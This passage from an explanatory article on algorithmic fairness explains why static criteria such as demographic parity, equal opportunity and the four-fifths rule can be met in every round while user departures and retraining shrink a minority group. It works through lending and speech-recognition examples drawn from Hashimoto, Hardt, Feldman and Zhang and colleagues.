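# Why static fairness criteria such as equal opportunity and demographic parity fail when users can leave

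## Background: fairness at one moment and a population that changes

The developer of a speech recogniser trains it on recordings. Once the product is in use, its users supply the most recordings, so the developer retrains the model on those from time to time. Suppose the recogniser makes more errors for speakers with a minority accent. Some of them may become discouraged and stop using it. The next model then learns from fewer recordings of that accent, and the speakers with that accent who stayed may get even worse service than before. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes this loop and calls it disparity amplification. The paper presents it as a possibility in any system retrained on user data, but does not measure it in a speech product.

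Algorithmic fairness studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people alike. The field has several standard tests for gaps between groups, and the common ones compare the groups in a single body of data. A developer could pass such a test at every retraining while the minority speakers gradually leave.

### The criteria on one table

Lending is an easier example than speech because a lender has only two options. A *group* is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as race or sex. The *label* is whether an applicant would repay, which the lender would like to know. The *decision* is whether the lender accepts or rejects the applicant. Applicants who would repay are *qualified*. The counts below are invented.

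| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 320 | 64 |
| Qualified, rejected | 80 | 16 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 80 | 36 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 320 | 84 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% |
| Group loss (error rate) | 20% | 26% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the lender accepts. The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified applicants it accepts (64 of 80 in group B), and the *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants it accepts (36 of 120). *Group loss* is the average error or penalty that a model imposes on the members of a group. If every wrong decision counts as 1 and every right one as 0, group loss equals the error rate. For group B, that is 52 wrong decisions out of 200, made up of 16 qualified applicants rejected and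 36 unqualified applicants accepted.

Three of the standard criteria are equations between such rates. Write G for the group, Y for the label (1 if the applicant would repay) and D for the decision (1 if the lender accepts):

```
Demographic parity:  Pr(D=1 | G=A) = Pr(D=1 | G=B)
Equal opportunity:   Pr(D=1 | Y=1, G=A) = Pr(D=1 | Y=1, G=B)
Equalised odds:      Pr(D=1 | Y=y, G=A) = Pr(D=1 | Y=y, G=B)   for y=1 and y=0
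```

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticised it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and proposed two alternatives, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, instead use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, but they note that their analysis is essentially the same under either definition.

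The lender in the table satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, yet group B still has a higher error rate. A group's loss counts both the qualified people the lender turns away and the unqualified people it accepts. In group B, 40% of applicants are qualified. The lender turns away 20% of them and accepts 30% of the unqualified applicants, so the group's loss is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26. Equal opportunity constrains only the 20% rate.

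Suppose the lender now accepts 24 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 36. The false positive rate falls to 20% and equalised odds holds, but the selection rate falls to 44% and demographic parity fails. Because the groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified, the lender can satisfy both criteria only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. A lender who accepted exactly the people who would repay would violate it by accepting 50% of group A and 40% of group B.

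A fourth test, the *four-fifths rule*, comes from US employment law. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination, sets it out in guidelines that date from 1978. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the table the ratio is 1. In the version with equalised odds it is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88, which passes. If the lender accepted only 12 unqualified applicants from group B, the ratio would drop to 0.76 and fail, although the true positive rate would stay the same.

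Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, brought the four-fifths ratio into computer science as a definition of *disparate impact*, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that selects one group much less often than another. This definition only loosely matches the law. As Feldman and colleagues note, the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula, and an employer can excuse a disparity by showing business necessity. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) also objects to equating the two. The EEOC's text has exceptions to the ratio as well. A smaller gap can count, for instance where an employer has disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are too small for it to be statistically significant.

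The rule's official standing has since weakened. According to the National Law Review, the US Justice Department announced an opinion in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November to rescind them. The opinion does not amend the employment discrimination statute or end private or state-law claims. Researchers still use the 0.80 threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies it to software that screens job applicants and also reports the gap in true positive rates.

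### What "static" means, and three ways for data to change

Every figure in the table comes from one set of applicants at one time. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of label, group and decision, meaning how often each combination occurs. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, so an auditor needs only the eight counts at the top of the table to check such a criterion. Feldman and colleagues note that their ratio also takes the data set as given and does not consider a broader pool of people. A survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, uses *static fairness* for criteria that assume a constant environment and assess a single snapshot of it.

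A static criterion is a condition on one fixed distribution. All the rates above are shares within a group, so they don't depend on the group's size. If a hundred people leave group B and every count halves, to 32, 8, 18 and 42, the rates stay the same, and the lender passes and fails the same tests as before.

Data are *non-stationary* when the distribution behind them changes over time. This can happen for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

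Some changes in a population come from outside events, such as a recession that lowers repayment in every group regardless of the lender's past decisions. Gohar and colleagues classify such cases as distribution shift, where a model operates in different conditions from those it was trained in.

Decisions can also change people's features. Zhang and colleagues describe a lender who equalises true positive rates by lending to more of the weaker applicants in a group whose credit scores already tend to predict default. Some of them fail to repay and their scores fall, so the group looks riskier the next time even though its members are the same.

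Decisions can also change a population by driving people away. If a speech recogniser fails on an accent, the next round may include fewer speakers with that accent, even though no one's accent has changed. Hashimoto and colleagues isolate this case in a model that keeps each group's data distribution fixed and lets only the groups' shares of the total change. *Performative prediction*, a framework in which deploying a model changes the data distribution it will later face, covers both changed features and departures, but not drift from outside causes.

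In practice the three are hard to tell apart. An auditor who sees a group's share of users fall from 20% to 16% cannot tell from that alone whether a rival's advertising or the model's errors caused the drop. Departures are a particular problem for a static criterion because it can miss them. Repeating the test can detect changed features if they alter the rates. But if people leave evenly from across a group, only the group's size changes, and the criteria compare rates, which don't depend on group size.

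### Counting who stays

To follow departures one needs a rule for how many users a group has from one round to the next. Hashimoto and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the same one, separately for each group:

```
next round's users = current users × retention rate + new arrivals
N(t+1) = r × N(t) + m
```

The *retention rate* r is the share of a group's users who stay from one round to the next. A *retention function* maps what a group experiences to its retention rate. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that retention falls as group loss rises, and in their simplest example it equals one minus the error rate. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the experience that determines retention depends on the application. It might be the average loss in medical diagnosis or speaker verification, and the rejection rate in loan or job applications.

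The lender in the table rejects half of each group, so if rejections drive people away, both groups leave at the same rate. If errors drive them away, group B leaves faster. We can't determine which is true from the static criteria.

With r and m constant and r below 1, the number of users settles down. At the steady state N* next round's number equals this round's, so N* = r × N* + m, which rearranges to

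```
N* = m / (1 − r)
```

The group's size stops changing at N*, where the number of people who leave each round, (1 − r) × N*, equals the number who arrive. From any other starting size, the distance to N* shrinks to r times its previous value each round.

Suppose the speech recogniser has 800 majority and 200 minority speakers, with the error rates of 20% and 26% from the table. If retention is one minus the error rate, the majority keeps 80% of its users each round and the minority keeps 74%. Suppose also that 160 majority and 40 minority speakers arrive each round, the same four-to-one ratio as the current users. The majority is already at its steady state, since 160 / 0.20 = 800. The minority's steady state is 40 / 0.26, or about 154 users. The minority shrinks from 200 to 188, then 179, then 173, and reaches about 156 after ten rounds. Its share of all users eventually falls from 20%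 to about 16%, even though the error rates for both groups stay the same.

With retention six points lower, the minority has almost a quarter fewer users. Group size is even more sensitive to retention in products that people rarely leave. At 98% retention a group settles at 50 times its arrivals per round, but at 96% it settles at only 25 times, so a two-point difference that could be mistaken for noise in a quarterly report halves the group. But because arrivals are constant, a group can never have fewer users than arrive in a single round. Its *share* can still approach zero if the other group's retention comes close to 100% and that group keeps growing.

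The equation assumes constant arrivals for simplicity. Zhang and colleagues say that their main conclusion also holds when arrivals are random, but neither version of the equation accounts for disappointed users who discourage their friends from joining. If that happens, the minority ends up smaller than the formula predicts.

Zhang and colleagues call the resulting gap between the groups' shares of current users *representation disparity*, and the term has that sense from here on. Hashimoto and colleagues use the same term for a low average loss alongside a high loss for a minority.

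### Training on the users who remain

The minority shrank in that example under a model that never changed. A developer who retrains brings in a second effect, through the way most models learn. *Average-loss training*, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, fits the model that has the smallest mean loss over all current users. No line in that procedure mentions groups, but group sizes enter all the same. Add up the losses of everyone in both groups and divide by the number of people:

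```
average loss = (N_A × L_A + N_B × L_B) / (N_A + N_B)
             = share_A × L_A + share_B × L_B
```

L_A and L_B are the two groups' losses. Each group is weighted by its share of users because every user counts once. For the recogniser, the average loss is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 26% = 21.2%.

The weights determine how large an increase in the minority's error rate can be offset by a given reduction in the majority's. Suppose a change to the model would cut the majority's error rate by one point and raise the minority's by three. The average would fall to 21.0%, so average-loss training would favor the changed model. With 800 majority and 200 minority users, a one-point reduction for the majority outweighs any increase of less than four points for the minority. Once the minority has shrunk to 154 users, that threshold rises to 5.2 points.

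Hashimoto and colleagues give a toy example of how group sizes affect a model that minimizes average loss. Every member of one group has the value −1, and every member of the other has +1. The model is a single number, and each person's loss is the squared distance from it. The number with the smallest average loss is the mean of all the values. If the groups are the same size, the mean is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If the group at −1 makes up 80% of the population, the mean moves to −0.6. Members of the larger group then lose 0.16 each, and members of the smaller group lose 2.56, sixteen times as much. The smaller group's loss rises only because its share of the population has fallen, since its members' values are the same as before.

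The toy case is deliberately harsh, because one number cannot suit both groups. If a single model can serve both groups as well as two separate models would, the weights hardly matter, and a small group is at a disadvantage only because the developer has fewer examples to learn from. Real products differ in how much serving one group better means serving another worse, and this has to be measured for each product.

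The weights remain when the developer adds a static criterion. In the formulation that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the developer minimises this same weighted sum, but only over models that satisfy a criterion such as equal opportunity. Which of those models is best still depends on how many people from each group are left.

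## The case for checking fairness at a single moment

Static criteria are now the usual way to make a model fair. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) calls it standard practice to adjust algorithms to satisfy requirements such as equal opportunity. There are good reasons for this, and the researchers who proposed the criteria gave most of them at the time.

### Setting a threshold for each group

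Many lenders already score each applicant and accept everyone above some threshold. Hardt and colleagues keep the score and change only the thresholds, after training is over. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a target true positive rate, say 80%, and sets each group's threshold so that 80% of the people in that group who would repay score above it. The lender then adds up the cost of turning away good customers and accepting defaulters, and tries another target. The total cost is a convex function of the target, meaning that its graph is a single valley, so a simple search finds the target with the lowest cost. That target gives each group one fixed threshold.

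Equalised odds is harder to reach because the groups have to match on two rates. Moving a group's threshold changes both rates together, and the trade-off between them depends on how well the score separates repayers from defaulters in that group. Often no pair of useful thresholds gives both groups the same two rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising some decisions. Applicants above an upper threshold always get the loan, those below a lower one never do, and those in between get it with a fixed probability. In a group that the score predicts well, this deliberately makes decisions less accurate, until they are no better than those for the worst-predicted group.

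The lender needs only the joint distribution of score, group and outcome to make these adjustments, so it can keep its existing training process. Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the score is close to the best possible predictor, the adjusted decisions are close to the best possible decisions that satisfy the criterion. The adjustment can't make up for a bad score, so they recommend that developers first invest in better features and more data, and adjust thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

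Hardt and colleagues studied what the criteria cost a lender, using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 for Asian, white, Hispanic and black people. They counted a person as a defaulter if the person failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The lender in the study breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so accepting a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have paid.

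| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable threshold in each group | 100% |
| Race blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal acceptance among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal acceptance among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal acceptance overall | 69.8% |

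Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, and demographic parity cost it 30.2%. Among people who would not default, black people had a much harder time qualifying than others under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, but an easier time under demographic parity.

These figures are calculated from score distributions, not actual loans, and they depend on how default is defined. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because its higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. At the same cutoff, the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. The ranking of the rules is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

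### Who pays for poor prediction

The scores in that study predicted default more accurately for white people, the majority, than for the minority groups. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that a small group isn't worth the effort of predicting well. It then turns away many members of that group who would have repaid, because it can't tell them from those who wouldn't.

Under equal opportunity, the lender bears more of the harm from an inaccurate score. If the score is poor at identifying repayers in some group, the lender has to lower that group's threshold until it accepts enough of them, which also means accepting more defaulters. The lender in the earlier table made 12 more bad loans to group B than it would have made at group A's false positive rate. It can avoid those losses by finding features that predict repayment better in group B, which applicants can't do themselves.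 Hardt and colleagues describe this as transferring the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected class to the decision maker.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues that equalised odds gives a lender a much stronger incentive to improve its predictions than equal opportunity does. Under equalised odds, the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the hardest one, so a single badly predicted group costs it money on all its customers, even if the group is small. Under equal opportunity, the cost of such a group is roughly proportional to its size.

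Hardt and colleagues make this argument informally, without modelling how much a firm would invest in accuracy. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2020) model that investment in *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* and reach a less hopeful result. They compare criteria such as equal opportunity with current law, which they read as requiring the same decision rule for everyone. A firm gains less from a more accurate algorithm under the fairness criteria than under a common rule, so a profit-maximising firm may invest less in accuracy. This can leave everyone worse off, including the group the criterion is meant to protect. Investment falls when mistakes are costly, which is when accuracy would otherwise be most valuable.

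The two arguments are about different quantities. Hardt and colleagues ask who bears the cost of a given level of inaccuracy, while a firm deciding whether to buy more data asks how much profit the next improvement would add. That added profit can be small even when inaccuracy costs the firm a lot. For a given lender, it depends on how quickly extra data improves predictions for the group.

Zhu (2023) supports equal opportunity for a different reason. Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because of beliefs about their group. In traditional economic models, those beliefs exist only in people's minds, so a regulator can't write rules about them. An algorithm's predictions make such beliefs explicit, so a regulator can require a firm to equalise true positive rates. Zhu shows that this requirement ends statistical discrimination, whereas affirmative action may not.

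### A certificate that covers many classifiers at once

A lender that satisfies equal opportunity has shown that one set of decisions meets that criterion. Feldman and colleagues wanted a guarantee about the data that would hold for any algorithm a company might use. They imagine an employer, Alice, who won't reveal her hiring algorithm, and an auditor, Bob, who has only the applicants' data. Bob tries to predict each applicant's group from the other features. If even the best predictor does little better than chance, no algorithm using those features can select the groups at very different rates, because the features contain too little information about group membership.

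Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of Bob's success. If 80% of the applicants come from the majority, he is right 80% of the time by guessing "majority" for everyone. Feldman and colleagues use the *balanced error rate*, which averages the error rates in the two groups:

```
BER = [ Pr(guess minority | majority) + Pr(guess majority | minority) ] / 2
```

Always guessing "majority" gives a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A data set is ε-predictable if some rule guesses the group with a balanced error rate of ε or less. The theorem is that a data set admits disparate impact if and only if it is (1/2 − β/8)-predictable, where β is the share of the minority that the classifier selects.

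The proof turns a discriminatory classifier into a guess about group. Suppose a classifier selects 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority. The ratio is 0.8, which is just low enough to count as disparate impact under their definition. Bob can guess that everyone the classifier selects belongs to the majority and everyone it rejects belongs to the minority. He is wrong about 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, so his balanced error rate is 45%. In general, disparate impact means that the classifier selects at least 1.25β of the majority, which gives

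```
BER ≤ [ β + (1 − 1.25β) ] / 2 = 1/2 − β/8
```

With β = 0.4 this is again 0.45. Conversely, if a rule guesses the group this well, an employer could select everyone it places in the majority, and the result would have disparate impact.

Suppose the best possible predictor of group has a balanced error rate of 47%. If a classifier had disparate impact and selected more than 24% of the minority, Bob could use its decisions to achieve a lower error rate, since 1/2 − 0.24/8 = 0.47. So no classifier that selects more than 24% of the minority can have disparate impact on these data, but one that selects 24% or less still could. An employer who hires 4% of the minority and 5% of the majority has a ratio of 0.8, but Bob's guess based on those decisions has a balanced error rate of 49.5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by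 interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

The certificate also relies on Bob having found the best predictor. Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine, a standard classification method, trained to minimise the balanced error rate. Another method might predict better. They see an advantage in this, because algorithms that find subtler proxies for group membership also help auditors detect those proxies. In their experiments on three data sets, the few cases that the procedure wrongly certified were very close to the threshold.

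If the data fail, Alice can ask for a repaired version. For a numerical feature, the repair ranks people within their own group and replaces each value with the median of the groups' values at that rank, which is the midpoint when there are two groups. In an invented example, women's SAT scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so the repair gives both 625. After the repair, the two groups have the same distribution, so no one can infer a person's gender from the score alone. The order within each group stays the same, so Alice can still choose the strongest candidates from each.

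Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so a classifier could still learn differences between groups in how the features are related. For example, two groups can have the same distribution of test scores and the same distribution of grades but differ in how often high scores go with high grades.

The repair makes a classifier worse at predicting the outcome, by an amount that varies a lot. On a data set of 48,842 people's incomes, a full repair by gender lowered the classifier's score from about 74% to 72%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. On a German credit data set of 1,000 people, a full repair by age lowered the score from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired features were useless to the lender. A company can choose a partial repair, which moves each value only some of the way to the midpoint.

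### What an auditor can check and a court can hear

None of these tests requires a theory of how people behave. An auditor can calculate last year's selection rates without one. A lender predicting whether its decisions will drive customers away would need assumptions about why they leave, and experts could dispute every one of those assumptions. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) rewrites several models of fairness over time, including Hashimoto and colleagues' model of repeated training, in a common causal notation that makes such assumptions explicit, but it doesn't recommend a particular model.

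Outsiders can also run the tests without the company's code. Hardt and colleagues point out that when the formula behind a score and its training data are secret, as they often are, a test based on scores and outcomes may be the only one possible. Some outcomes can still be missing, because a lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The credit study avoided this by counting defaults on any account. Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule need only the decisions and the applicants' groups.

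In court, a simple ratio gives both sides something definite to argue about. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 74%, which fails the four-fifths rule. The doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer's use of intelligence tests and high school diplomas. As Feldman and colleagues explain, the court did so without finding that the employer had based its decisions explicitly on race.

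Plaintiffs now bring such claims against software companies. HR Dive reports that in 2025 a federal court in California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for age discrimination against Workday, which sells hiring software. Workday argues that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact.

The methods for satisfying a criterion may be harder to defend than the criterion. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group means using race in the decision. Feldman and colleagues discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which an employer set aside the results of a promotion test because they had a disparate impact. The Supreme Court found that doing so discriminated against the majority. The Justice Department similarly objected in 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised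 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal to rescind the guidelines has since gone to the White House for review.

### A feedback loop that demographic parity breaks

Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity partly because it reduces a predictor's utility when the groups differ in how many members are qualified. That difference may result from earlier decisions. In the model that Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues built in *Dynamic fairness* (2019), earlier decisions do cause the difference, and demographic parity is the only common criterion that prevents permanent inequality.

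Their example has 100 people in a protected group and 200 others. Everyone has a score, and in each round the 50 people with the highest scores are the ones who would succeed. The classifier accepts exactly those 50. Since it makes no mistakes, it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, and it does so without using anyone's group. Acceptance then raises a group's mean score in the next round:

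```
next mean = 0.5 × current mean + 5 × acceptance rate
```

In lending, the first term stands for the money people spend and the second for the wealth loans bring into the group. Suppose the mean score is 1.6 in the protected group and 1.7 in the other. With the exponential distribution of scores that Paaßen and colleagues assume, the top 50 include about 15.5% of the protected group and 17.3% of the others. The means then become 1.57 and 1.71, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.14. The gap keeps growing until the protected group's mean reaches zero and the other group receives all 50 loans, with a mean of 2.5. By then nobody in the protected group counts as qualified, so equal opportunity no longer applies to that group.

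Demographic parity requires the lender to accept the same share of each group, here 50 out of 300, or 16.7%. From the same starting means, the groups' next means are 1.63 and 1.68. The gap halves every round, and both means approach 5/3. Once the means are equal, the best candidates in each group are also the best overall, so the classifier makes no mistakes and satisfies the other criteria too. In the first round, parity gives about one of the 50 places to someone outside the top 50.

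The result depends on acceptance always helping the group, even when the accepted person later fails. But a loan that ends in default can lower the borrower's score. Paaßen and colleagues say that their model is "not necessarily realistic" and that they only want to show that context can matter. The model also keeps the sizes of the two groups fixed, so rejection lowers a group's scores but never causes anyone to leave. It therefore supports demographic parity as a remedy for changes in people's features, but leaves open what happens when people can leave.

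### Guarantees about one joint distribution

Hardt and colleagues conclude that satisfying their criterion does not prove fairness and that it should be used to find problems that need a closer look. To show why, they construct two situations that most people would judge differently. In one, the best predictor of repayment uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no test based only on that distribution can distinguish them.

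The joint distribution also contains no information about who will stay. Let P(v) be the share of people with some combination v of group, features, label and decision, and let s(v) be the share of those people who stay. Without new arrivals, the distribution in the next round is

```
P_next(v) = P(v) × s(v) / (average of s over everyone)
```

Equal opportunity and the certificate against disparate impact are both conditions on P, and neither limits s. Two populations can have identical joint distributions today and very different ones next year because people in one of them have an alternative they can switch to.

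A guarantee of equal true positive rates can fail when some members of a group are more likely to leave than others. The lender accepted 64 of group B's 80 qualified applicants and rejected 16, a true positive rate of 80%. Suppose half of those rejected don't come back, everyone else does, and the lender decides as before. It now accepts 64 of 72, or 89%, while group A's rate is still 80%. By this measure, the lender has started to favour group B. If it restored equality by lowering group B's rate to 80%, it would reject about six more qualified people from group B, which has just lost eight.

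Departures can undo a repair of the features in the same way. Suppose that after a repair, half of each group has high scores and half has low scores, so the score carries no information about group. If half of group B's high scorers then leave, only a third of those who remain in group B have high scores. A lender who accepts only high scorers now accepts 50% of group A and 33% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. The certificate was correct for the data Bob examined, but Alice now makes her decisions on different data.

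Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument also assumes a fixed population. While group B stays, the lender has to predict better to reduce the cost of serving it fairly. When people can leave, their departure also saves the lender money. If group B shrinks from 200 to 154 people and the rates stay the same, the 12 extra bad loans fall to about nine even if the model doesn't improve. Under equalised odds, the lender has even more to gain from losing a small, badly predicted group altogether, because it would no longer have to classify its other customers as poorly as that group.

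## How a group can shrink while the criterion is met, and the proposal to equalise what drives people away

A lender's average loss falls when customers from a badly predicted group leave, even if its model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when the lender keeps retraining on its remaining customers and satisfies a fairness criterion every time. They found that one group's share of the customers can keep falling even though the criterion is met in every round. They propose finding out why people leave, then choosing a criterion that equalises that cause across groups.

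### The same decisions with two reasons for leaving

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a lender every round, and half of each group would repay. The lender accepts 80% of the qualified people in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But its score is less accurate at identifying defaulters in group B, so the lender accepts 40% of the unqualified people there and only 10% of those in group A. Group A's loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, and group B's is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30.

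The lender could satisfy demographic parity instead. It currently selects 45% of group A and 60% of group B, so it would raise group B's threshold until it selected 45% of each group. It would then accept 60% of group B's qualified people and 30% of its unqualified people, and group B's loss would rise to 0.35.

The number of customers the lender ends up with depends on why they leave. We assume that the share of a group that leaves each round equals the group's loss if errors drive people away, or its rejection rate if rejections do. With 100 arrivals per round, each group's size settles at 100 divided by the share who leave, because arrivals then equal departures.

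| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Loss | Rejection rate | Size if errors drive people away | Size if rejections do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either criterion | 80% | 10% | 0.15 | 55% | 667 | 182 |
| Group B, equal opportunity | 80% | 40% | 0.30 | 40% | 333 | 250 |
| Group B, demographic parity | 60% | 30% | 0.35 | 55% | 286 | 182 |

Which criterion keeps the groups closer in size depends on why people leave. If errors drive people away, equal opportunity leaves group A twice as large as group B, and demographic parity widens the gap because the lender makes more errors by rejecting qualified people to lower group B's selection rate. If rejections drive people away, demographic parity keeps the groups equal, while equal opportunity makes group B larger because the lender mistakenly accepts so many of its unqualified members.

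Zhang and colleagues give the general formula for the ratio at which the groups settle, where r is a group's final retention rate:

```
N_A / N_B  →  (arrivals_A / arrivals_B) × (1 − r_B) / (1 − r_A)
```

With equal arrivals and departure rates of 15% and 30%, the ratio is 2.

### What retraining adds

The thresholds in the table are fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the lender chooses new ones every round by solving what they call the one-shot problem:

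```
minimise     share_A × L_A(θ_A) + share_B × L_B(θ_B)
subject to   the fairness criterion on θ_A and θ_B
```

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two thresholds, and L_A and L_B are the resulting losses. The problem is "one-shot" because the lender considers only its current customers and ignores how its decisions will affect who comes back.

Suppose the lender under equal opportunity considers accepting 90% of qualified people instead of 80%. It would have to lower both thresholds, and would then accept 14% of the unqualified people in group A and 58% of those in group B. Group A's loss would fall from 0.15 to 0.12, and group B's would rise from 0.30 to 0.34. While the groups are the same size, this would raise the average loss from 0.225 to 0.230, so the lender stays at 80%. Once errors have brought the groups to 667 and 333 customers, the same change lowers the average loss from 0.200 to 0.193,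 so the lender makes it. Group A then grows to 833 and group B shrinks to 294, so group B's share of customers falls from 33% to 26%.

An auditor who tests equal opportunity before and after the change will find that it holds both times. The change looks like progress, since the lender now accepts 90% of the qualified people in each group.

The change benefits the lender even before the group sizes settle, as soon as group A makes up more than four-sevenths of customers. If the lender starts with 100 people from each group and retrains every round, group A passes that share in the fifth round.

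Equal opportunity makes group B's threshold depend on group A's size. Suppose the best target is 90% for group A and 80% for group B. A lender that could set the two thresholds independently would use these targets whatever the sizes of the groups. Under equal opportunity, it has to use one target for both, and as group A grows, the compromise moves towards 90%. A product that uses one model for everyone, such as a speech recogniser, requires a similar compromise even without a fairness criterion.

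### When the gap keeps widening

Zhang and colleagues call the general pattern the *monotonicity condition*. It holds if, whenever a group's share rises, the lender's new decisions raise that group's retention rate and lower the other group's. In the example, group A's retention rises from 85% to 88% and group B's falls from 70% to 66%.

Their first theorem assumes that the condition holds from each round to the next, that the groups start in the same ratio as their arrivals, and that both are growing at first, as they would be for a new product with hardly any users. Then whichever group has the higher retention rate in the first round gains share in every later round, and the difference in retention keeps growing. If the two rates are equal in the first round, they stay equal, and each group's share stays the same.

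The second theorem covers a common case in which the monotonicity condition holds. People leave in response to the same loss that the lender minimises, each group's features stay the same, and the lender's decisions change the groups' losses whenever the shares change. The proof takes only a few lines. Let s be group A's share now and s′ a larger share later. Let L_A and L_B be the losses under the thresholds that the lender picks now, and L_A′ and L_B′ the losses under those it picks later. Each pair of thresholds is the best one at the time, so

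```
s × L_A   + (1 − s) × L_B    ≤  s × L_A′ + (1 − s) × L_B′
s′ × L_A′ + (1 − s′) × L_B′  ≤  s′ × L_A + (1 − s′) × L_B
```

Adding the two lines and dividing by s′ − s gives

```
L_A′ − L_A  ≤  L_B′ − L_B
```

The losses can't both have fallen, because then the lender would have preferred the later thresholds from the start. They can't both have risen, because then it would have kept the earlier ones. So group A's loss falls and group B's rises.

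This argument requires only that the fairness criterion allow the same pairs of thresholds in both rounds. It therefore applies to equal opportunity, demographic parity and a rule that both groups must have the same threshold. It also applies to Zhang and colleagues' version of equal opportunity, which equalises false positive rates.

The third and fourth theorems cover a lender that uses a single score. They assume that wherever the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap, qualified people become more common and unqualified people less common as the score rises. The groups' shares then determine exactly one best pair of thresholds. As one group's share grows, both thresholds move in the same direction, towards the best value for that group and away from the other group's. The thresholds eventually converge, and the groups settle at the ratio in the formula above.

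The lender never moves past the thresholds that suit group A best, because both groups would do worse beyond them. In the example, group B can't fall below 294 members as long as 100 new people arrive every round. Zhang and colleagues warn that a group may disappear from the system, but with constant arrivals only its share of users can shrink to nothing.

Their fourth theorem also covers people who leave because they object to a lender or grant programme rewarding unqualified members of their group. To capture this, they subtract the share of the group that is unqualified and accepted from the share that is qualified and accepted. In the example, the difference is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 for group A and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for group B. This difference always equals the qualified share of the group minus the group's loss, so within a group, people leave faster when the loss goes up, as before.

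If rejections drive people away instead, equal opportunity leaves the lender in the example with 182 people from group A and 250 from group B. Group A now makes up 42% of customers, well below four-sevenths, so the lender keeps the 80% target when it retrains and the groups stay the same size. If it switched to 90% anyway, it would reject fewer people in both groups, and both would grow. So the gap widens from round to round only if the lender's objective is close enough to people's reasons for leaving.

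### When people's features change as well

Zhang and colleagues' fifth theorem lets the features within each group change. Suppose the thresholds are rising, so the lender rejects more qualified people and accepts fewer unqualified ones. Qualified people may become more likely to leave, so that a smaller share of those who remain are qualified. Or the share of qualified people in each group may stay the same, but qualified people work to raise their scores, so fewer of them remain in the middle range, where the lender finds it hard to tell who is qualified.

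In both cases, a person with a middling score is now less likely to be qualified, so the lender raises its thresholds again. The theorem shows that the gap between the groups then widens faster than it would with fixed features, provided the features change slowly compared with the lender's decisions. Credit scores may meet this condition, since they take time to change. In the second case, people's efforts to get better decisions speed up the process that works against one of the groups, which is discouraging.

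### Equalising the cause of departure

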